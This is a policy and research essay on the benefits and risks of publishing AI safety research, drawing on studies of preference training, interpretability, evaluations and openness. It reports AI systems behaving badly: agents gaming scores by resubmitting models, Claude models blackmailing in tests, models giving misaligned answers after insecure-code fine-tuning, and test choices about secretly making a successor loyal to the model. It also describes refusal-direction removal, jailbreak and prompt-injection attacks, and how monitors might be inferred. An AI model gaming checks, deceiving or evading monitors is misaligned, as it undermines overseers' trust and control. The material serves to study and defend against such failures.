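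$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other, and Bradley and Terry's formula needs only that difference. The developer can therefore drop the reward model and adjust the language model directly until it predicts people's recorded choices well. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, the formula gives the preferred answer a 61 per cent chance of being chosen.

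The Stanford group used models of at most about 6 billion parameters and tested its method partly on preference data that Anthropic had published. A university with modest computing power had improved on the companies' method, but it relied on what they had published.

Two groups arrived at sparse autoencoders for language models almost simultaneously. A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes a model's internal activity hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each piece of activity, $x$, as a combination of only a few of them. In a common version, training minimises

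$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the second penalises using many features $f_i$ at once. With luck, a feature then corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or DNA sequences.

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked outside the large companies, posted their results on sparse autoencoders on 15 September 2023. Anthropic published a longer study on 4 October. Both drew on earlier public work, including Anthropic's research and early results from the start-up Conjecture. Anthropic and OpenAI then applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, which no outsider could have done without the companies' help. Google DeepMind published hundreds of trained autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models.

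Wide adoption doesn't prove that a method makes AI safer. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique at recognising harmful requests, and the team gave them lower priority. Publishing this disappointing result probably saved other groups a good deal of effort.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that a single pattern in each model's internal activity, the "refusal direction", largely controlled whether it refused a request. Removing the pattern stopped the refusals, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless requests. Finding it required access to the models' internals, which a chat window doesn't provide. People have since used the technique to remove refusals from the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, and researchers have used it to strengthen refusals.

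Emergent misalignment shows how much outsiders can learn without a closed model's weights. Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. About 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, and it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent deceit seems to have mattered more than the code.

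Betley and colleagues found a similar effect in open-weight models. OpenAI then used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause in GPT-4o and found features that resembled a "toxic persona". It also found that a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage. Outsiders had discovered the problem in a company's model, and the company partly explained it with a technique that other outsiders had helped develop.

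A different list of cases would produce a different score. For example, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, came from Anthropic. All five cases above still support open research, because each group needed other people's published work. Three also relied heavily on open weights, but the models were mostly small, and the researchers didn't need the most dangerous ones to be released.

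### Who publishes, and what they hold back

Counts of papers give a broader picture than a few famous cases, but they depend heavily on the definition of safety research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used a broad definition and found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used a much narrower definition and found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

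In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues compared five companies with six American universities. The researchers classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers that these organisations published between January 2020 and March 2025, or about one in eight, as research on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems such as bias after release.

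People outside the leading companies almost certainly write most safety papers. That doesn't mean they produce most of the progress, since a count of papers gives the same weight to one that nearly every developer uses and one that nobody reads. The gap in subjects that Strauss and colleagues found is probably more useful than the count. Companies have obvious reasons to study how to make a product behave well, but weaker reasons to publish evidence of the harm it does after release.

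Companies also seem to be publishing less freely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The company could delay generative AI papers that it considered strategic by six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company now releasing the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

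Such a delay mostly protects Google's commercial lead and needn't hold back safety work. But according to the same report, the company had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. If the researchers' account is right, the company withheld a safety finding from the public for business reasons.

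The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some questions and added companies in 2025, so growing secrecy doesn't explain the whole fall. But Meta, which they had scored before, dropped from 60 to 31.

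IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a large company can evidently disclose a lot and stay in business. Meta scored badly even though it has published the weights of many models. The index measures what companies disclose about their models, not the safety research they produce, so a company could score badly and still publish excellent papers.

### The companies' advantages, and automated researchers

Konwinski estimates that training a new version of a leading model costs billions of dollars in total, and says universities can hardly get access to the most advanced systems. Companies can also study their models months before anyone else sees them. If a new kind of failure appears only in the most capable models, company employees will have the first chance to notice it.

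The companies may soon have a third advantage, enough computing power to run large numbers of automated researchers. Anthropic had earlier set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on training strong models under the supervision of weaker ones, with a shared forum for their findings. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a more varied task, in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. These included deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user.

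For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, and trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could read it. The agents weren't allowed to train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

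On each test, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests by taking their geometric mean. With three tests, closing 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap gives 40 per cent overall, and making no progress on one test gives zero regardless of the other results. This favours methods that improve on every test over those that do well on most but neglect one.

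The agents made progress on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to propose their own training methods. Each researcher had up to eight hours. They proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

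This comparison was quite unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues largely acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and Chen and colleagues reported the best. With that many attempts, some of the winning score is probably luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to other abilities, but the humans had no good way to detect such damage without running experiments. Anthropic says it treats the result less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labour, in which Claude finds promising methods and humans refine them.

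Anthropic's headline figures on deception exaggerate the difference between the automated researchers and the humans. In those figures, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, which implies that the best human idea closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

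The study is also limited to failures that people already know how to measure, and some of the most worrying ones, such as a model hiding its intentions well, may have no good test. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. They warn that a future system might try harder to escape detection.

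One part of the study was possible only inside Anthropic, because Chen and colleagues gave the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of its safety training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet was working to improve results on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, while Anthropic's normal training has many other aims. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the rest of that training is nearly useless.

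The main experiment was surprisingly cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five of them running for 48 hours would cost

$$5 \times 48 \times \$4 = \$960$$

before the cost of the chips for training and testing. Anthropic published the code, and the small models came from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Ai2. A university could repeat much of this work, as long as Anthropic or another company sold it access to a capable enough model. If results keep improving with more agents and longer experiments, however, the advantage will go to whoever has the most computing power, and a large community of human researchers may count for less than it does now.

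The agents also depended on published research. Almost all their methods for sycophancy built on one published technique, 95 per cent of those for power-seeking used preference optimisation (mostly the Stanford method), and their defences against jailbreaks edited the refusal direction. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading one another's results, it fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. These were single runs, so the differences could be partly chance, but the agents did worse both times, and the comparisons are about the closest thing to a controlled test of whether sharing research helps.

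### What the Open Secure AI Alliance has delivered

The most prominent attempt to organise open work on AI security is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and dozens of other companies launched on 27 July 2026 (Avcioglu, 2026). Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that defenders need models and tools they can inspect and run themselves. The alliance also uses the piece to lobby governments to treat open models as defensive assets.

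Eight days later the alliance had more than 120 members, and NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* listed many contributions from them. Some were new, such as a safety filter that the French company Mistral released that day. Others, including Microsoft's testing toolkit PyRIT, had existed for years, so the list exaggerates what the alliance had achieved. Most of the tools control the software around a model, for example by checking an AI agent's identity, limiting what it can access or recording what it did. These controls would have been useful against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they are closer to ordinary computer security than to making a model honest.

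The alliance's first joint proposal was the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) explains that the industry had no standard way to report and learn from security failures involving agents. Under the draft, members would report incidents and near misses confidentially, warn the people affected, and turn recurring failures into published advice. Cybersecurity Dive mentions a 72-hour limit for telling customers. The confidentiality is sensible, and it shows that even committed advocates of openness want to keep some information private for a while. But the system described in Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) is only a draft for discussion. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as the only proposal open for comment.

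Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, in a move announced on 2 September. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) says the organisations presented this as giving the work a neutral home. The clearest result so far came on 1 December with Model Risk Bench, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes as a free set of tools for finding weaknesses in a model, training it to correct them and measuring the effect. Nvidia and Microsoft also wrote a shared list of risks, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses in a public index of open and closed models. The index includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so a model can't rank first by refusing everything.

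Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not joined the alliance by October. Asked whether the alliance was merely symbolic, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford pointed to the number of companies taking part, but admitted that some would always wonder whether sharing was best for their business. The number of members is poor evidence of how much they will share. Meta and IBM launched a different group, the AI Alliance, in 2023 to promote open science, but Meta's best model was closed less than three years later. Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call* had urged the group's members to be open about their own practices too.

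Companies outside the alliance also release open tools. In November OpenAI worked with Cisco, an alliance member, on Shirudo, open-source software that blocks attacks on known flaws in Linux systems until their owners can install a permanent fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* notes that the only evidence so far that it works is one successful test by its developers.

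Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a third-hand account of reporting by The Information, says the leading closed developers Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards organisation independent of government. The companies hadn't decided whether the organisation would test models itself. Such a body could produce good standards, but it would do little to reassure people who think a few companies already decide too much.

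### Why the record can't settle it

A fair comparison would require knowing what both the research community and the companies have discovered, but the companies' public record is incomplete. Outsiders can't see the safety methods a company uses but never describes, or the promising ideas it tried and dropped. The companies' published papers don't show whether they are well ahead of public research, as IBM and the NSA were when they kept differential cryptanalysis secret, or have discovered little beyond what they've published.

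The research community and the companies are also hard to separate. Closed companies write many of the most influential papers in the open literature, so its success is partly theirs. Chen was a fellow at Anthropic, and one of his two co-authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley. Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, who reported ChatGPT's memorised text to OpenAI as outsiders, worked at Google DeepMind. Unlike most independent researchers, they had the salary and colleagues that came with working at a rival company.

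No experiment can compare the past decade with one in which every company published everything, or one in which none published anything. Companies could make the comparison easier by disclosing, after a delay, which safety methods they had used and when they had found them. Don Coppersmith made such a disclosure about DES in 1994, twenty years after the fact. Until then, outsiders had no reliable way of knowing how far behind they had been.

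## Can publishing safety research do harm?

Publishing safety research can do harm, but nobody has documented much of it so far. Most of the danger comes from particular details, such as a working attack, and researchers can usually withhold those while publishing the rest. The case for more secrecy rests largely on the harm that future findings might make possible.

### How researchers started to hold back

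OpenAI launched in December 2015 and encouraged its researchers to publish. On 2 January 2016, according to Internal Tech Emails, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk about an article on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. Sutskever reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. He expected OpenAI to become less open over time and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He added, in the passage that Willison (2024) reprints, that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued it and complained that it had become a de facto closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft (Fortune, *OpenAI emails show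 Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business*, 2024).

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) distinguished kinds of openness that Sutskever's email had treated together. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities worried him more, because it could tighten the race to build advanced AI. A developer whose lead shrinks from a year to a month, for example, can no longer spend six months on safety without falling behind. Bostrom's distinction is useful only if people can tell safety findings from other science, and much of the later argument has been about whether they can.

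In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. It feared that a better understanding of AI would also help people build more powerful systems. Two years later MIRI said the research had largely failed. Outsiders couldn't learn much from the failure, since they had never seen most of the work.

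OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 partly as an experiment in publication norms. It published the paper at once but released the model in four sizes from February to November, watching for misuse between releases. By August, two graduate students had built their own copy of the largest version with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave people time to study the model, but it probably prevented little harm, because GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous and others could reproduce it.

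OpenAI later disclosed less. It left GPT-4's size, training data and methods out of its 2023 report on the model, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, a recurring problem when companies withhold research.

### Safety work that makes models more capable

Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal computations to work out how it produces its answers. In 2022 Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a model that detect when the current word has appeared before and predict the word that followed it last time. Once "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, the model predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". Researchers at Stanford then used small tasks based on this ability to find out what alternatives to the transformer lacked, and built a new design, H3, that predicted text almost as well as a transformer.

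Some safety researchers took H3 as a warning that their field was speeding up AI. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan examined this concern in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They found that most improvements in capability had come from broad insights plus trial and error, and very few from interpretability. But they thought this might only mean that interpretability wasn't yet good enough to be useful, and that its value for safety and for capabilities would probably grow together. They also warned that five harmless minor papers would be little evidence that a major one is safe, because a few publications are likely to account for most of the effect.

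The researchers they consulted disagreed widely. One, who signed as Lucius, thought real safety might require understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood that much could probably also build far better models. Neel Nanda agreed that success would help both safety and capabilities, but he wanted a large, thriving field and thought newcomers worried far too much about causing harm. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wanted interpretability researchers to share results freely with one another but not with the rest of the world. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he said his main aim was to keep people aware that there was a trade-off.

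H3 is weak evidence for secrecy. Chan later wrote, in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that H3 had helped prompt the article but shouldn't change anyone's mind much. The long study of attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate words to one another, may be a better example. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits that study with many fundamental improvements to models. He offers this as proof that interpretability is worthwhile, which it is, but Soares could cite the same improvements as a reason for caution.

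Learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, probably had a bigger effect than any interpretability paper. Stephen Casper, whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, pointed out that learning from human feedback was "currently changing the world" while people argued about interpretability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety and general ability go together. They took 26 chat models' scores on a dozen ability tests, put the scores on a common scale, and found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. If $B_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test, the model's overall capability score is

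$$C_i = \sum_j B_{ij} w_j$$

They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

| Safety test | What a model has to do well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **ETHICS** | Recognise everyday moral considerations | 82% |
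| **TruthfulQA** | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| **MT-Bench** | Give answers that people prefer | 79% |
| **Discrim-Eval** | Treat different groups of people alike | 33% |
| **MACHIAVELLI** | Avoid ruthless behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| **Sycophancy** | Avoid echoing the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, students' maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 82 per cent. A developer could train a bigger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score, and advertise this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

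Ren and colleagues' results undermine the idea that a paper is safe to publish because its subject is safety. They don't show that every method that raises a TruthfulQA score also makes a model more capable, because a pattern across models needn't hold for changes to one model. A method that reduces sycophancy, which got worse as the models they studied became more capable, is less likely to be a capability advance presented as safety research. Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess which safety tests would correlate with capability, and recommend that anyone who publishes a new one report that correlation.

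A safety paper that helps capabilities may help them only a little, because far more people work on making models better than on making them safe. For the same reason, the paper may add a lot to safety work. This is a good reason to publish most safety research, but a weaker one for publishing a rare finding that would make training much cheaper.

### Papers that describe attacks

An attack paper shows how to defeat a system or a defence. Hall and colleagues write that such papers were once controversial in computer security but are now common. In favour of publishing them, they argue that the flaw already exists, so an attacker may find it whether or not anyone writes about it. A good paper also explains why the attack works, suggests a remedy, and teaches other designers what to avoid.

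Published attacks have exposed weak AI defences that developers might otherwise have relied on. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, which is close to pure obscurity. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. In October 2025 a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 newer defences, mostly against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and defeated most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

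Attackers read published safety research. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" led to "abliterated" models, which are modified to stop refusing requests. But people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, so the paper mainly made an existing kind of misuse more convenient.

The 2018 and 2025 studies also concerned defences that few people yet depended on. Publishing a prompt that defeats a working biological-weapons filter is riskier, because it helps people who could copy the prompt but could never have discovered it. These people are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Researchers can often explain the weakness without publishing the prompt. If a novice could rebuild the prompt from the explanation alone, researchers should delay publishing the explanation too, and use coordinated disclosure to tell the developer first.

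### Why test questions can stay secret

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their answers. Suppose a model behaves safely in 60 per cent of the situations a test describes, but has memorised the right answers to a quarter of the questions. If the true rate is $p$ and the memorised share is $c$, the model's score is

$$c + (1-c)p = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.7$$

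so it looks safer than it is by ten percentage points.

Published tests can end up in the data used to train AI models. BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, marked its files with a unique code so that developers could find them and leave them out of training. OpenAI still found that parts of it were in GPT-4's training data, and excluded BIG-bench from its reported results. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote about 1,200 new school maths problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models showed little difference.

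A developer can also spoil a safety test without copying any questions. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) describes training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented temptations that resembled a blackmail test. The model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but this was a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere, since it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

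Keeping test questions secret is therefore defensible and fits Kerckhoffs's principle quite well. The questions work like a key, because the testers can publish how they write and score them, and replace them if they leak. A developer that knows the method but not the questions can still prepare for the test, but mostly by making the model better at the general task.

Secret questions are harder to check, however, and the people who hold them may have conflicts of interest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems that Epoch AI produced, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI didn't disclose this until December 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. A tester can reduce these concerns by saying who has seen the questions, letting independent experts inspect them, and publishing old sets after replacing them.

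### Do stories about bad AI make AI worse?

Models learn about AI systems from internet text, including science fiction and safety researchers' accounts of how AI might deceive people. When a developer tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw on those accounts to predict how an assistant would behave. Researchers call the resulting danger self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary text. A second got the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human characters, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Two more got the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The documents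 included mock research papers, news stories and film plots.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers based the first group of questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents covered the situations in that group. They based the second group on a textbook and left its situations out of the documents to see whether the effects would spread.

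| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 45% | 40% |
| **Most AI discussion removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **Bad AI added** | 51% | 40% |
| **Good AI added** | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about misbehaving AI had a modest effect on the questions they covered and none on the others. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect on both kinds of question, and worked much better than removing AI discussion. Many of these documents described a tempting bad action and explained why the AI rejected it, so discussing misbehaviour isn't necessarily harmful.

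Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to be assistants. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

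These models were small, were tested only on multiple-choice questions and were trained without the reinforcement learning that leading companies use. The researchers also trained each kind of model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, with one version trained on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones. On the original questions the results were in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations the two versions behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a version trained on neither set. When the models acted as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference on average.

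Anthropic got more encouraging results with different material. It concluded that blackmail by earlier Claude models in tests came largely from pretraining, and that later training had failed to suppress it. Training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate runs, models that started out better behaved than the others remained so through further reinforcement learning. Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic also said the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic's experiments are much stronger evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining than that it came from any particular kind of text.

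None of this research isolates the effect of publishing safety papers. The filter also removed films, novels and news, which safety researchers don't control. A developer worried about such text can filter its own training data or add better examples. Adding examples lowered the scores of Tice and colleagues' models on ability tests by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Asking researchers to stop describing how AI might go wrong would be much more burdensome, with a less certain benefit.

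Detailed accounts of how developers monitor their models are a more serious concern. Tice and colleagues note that such text could help a model infer when someone is checking its reasoning. Researchers can still publish it with a marker that lets developers exclude it from training data. But a model with web access could find the text anyway, so a monitor that works only while it is hidden from the model has the usual weakness of security through obscurity.

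### What withholding costs

Tice and colleagues could afford their experiment partly because other people had published their work. They built their ordinary model from one that *Deep Ignorance* had released, instead of training it from scratch. A full training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip that rents for roughly $2 an hour, so repeating the work would have cost about $40,000. OpenAI in turn reused Tice and colleagues' documents and published a disappointing result within weeks of the group's revised paper.

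Publishing also exposes mistakes. The first public draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted in December 2025 with a request for criticism, reported that documents about bad AI raised the rate of bad choices from 41 to 61 per cent. After revising the experiment, the researchers found a rise from 45 to 51 per cent. The draft also claimed that harmless extra training made the ordinary model revert to its earlier bad behaviour. The effect disappeared when they repeated that test with far more data, and they concluded that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". A team that keeps its work private can also correct its errors, but it has fewer people to notice them, and other groups that hear about a result informally may never hear of the correction.

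Secrecy would be hardest on people outside the main institutions. One supporter of closed interpretability research admitted that he mostly meant keeping results within a single group, and that he had no better answer for independent researchers or small organisations. Soares's wider network would need a way to decide whom to trust, and would probably leave out people whom no member had met.

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's article, quoting the blogger 1a3orn, added that interpretability partly involves building tools, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Someone who thinks those six months could decide whether humanity survives would refuse that trade, and no evidence yet settles which of them is right.

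### One finding, five decisions

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend that researchers publish their work widely unless it has a high potential for improving capabilities, in which case they should show it to a few trusted people first. This approach works better when researchers apply it to each part of a finding separately.

Suppose a university team discovers a pattern in the internal activity of open-weight models that appears when a model hides a mistake from its user. A monitor that looks for this pattern catches 90 per cent of cover-ups and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest conversations. The team has also found a sentence that makes several models, including two closed ones, hide mistakes far more often. A criminal could plant it in a web page for other people's AI agents to read. The team has accidentally discovered, too, that training on the pattern cuts the cost of teaching a model to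 program by a third.

| Part of the finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| **The monitor, its code and its error rates** | Publish now |
| **The sentence that causes cover-ups** | Tell the affected developers now and publish after 90 days |
| **The 400 test situations** | Publish 40 as examples and share the rest privately with independent testers |
| **Thousands of conversations with dishonest models** | Publish now, with a marker so that developers can leave them out of training |
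| **The cheaper training method** | Leave out, show to a few outside reviewers, and decide again in six months |

The team should publish the monitor quickly because other people need to check it. If 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a cover-up, the monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so more than half its alarms are false. A company that read only "catches 90 per cent" might rely on the monitor too much. Another group may know how to reduce the false alarms.

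The team should delay publishing the sentence because the companies can block it or retrain their closed models. After 90 days, even if one company has done nothing, the team should explain why the sentence works, since users need to know about the weakness. It can leave out the exact wording if the sentence still works. Copies of the open-weight models will stay vulnerable, but their users can add a filter once they know what to look for. If the sentence instead defeated safeguards against biological weapons, the team should withhold the wording indefinitely and describe the weakness only in general terms.

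The training method is the hardest part, because the companies that need to hear about the sentence are also the ones that would gain most from cheaper training. The team should report only the sentence to them, and ask people who don't work for an AI developer to review the training method. If the reviewers find that the method is already well known, or that the saving disappears in larger models, the team can publish it. If the saving is real and the monitor works without the method, the team has little safety reason to publish it, though it should expect someone else to find the method eventually.
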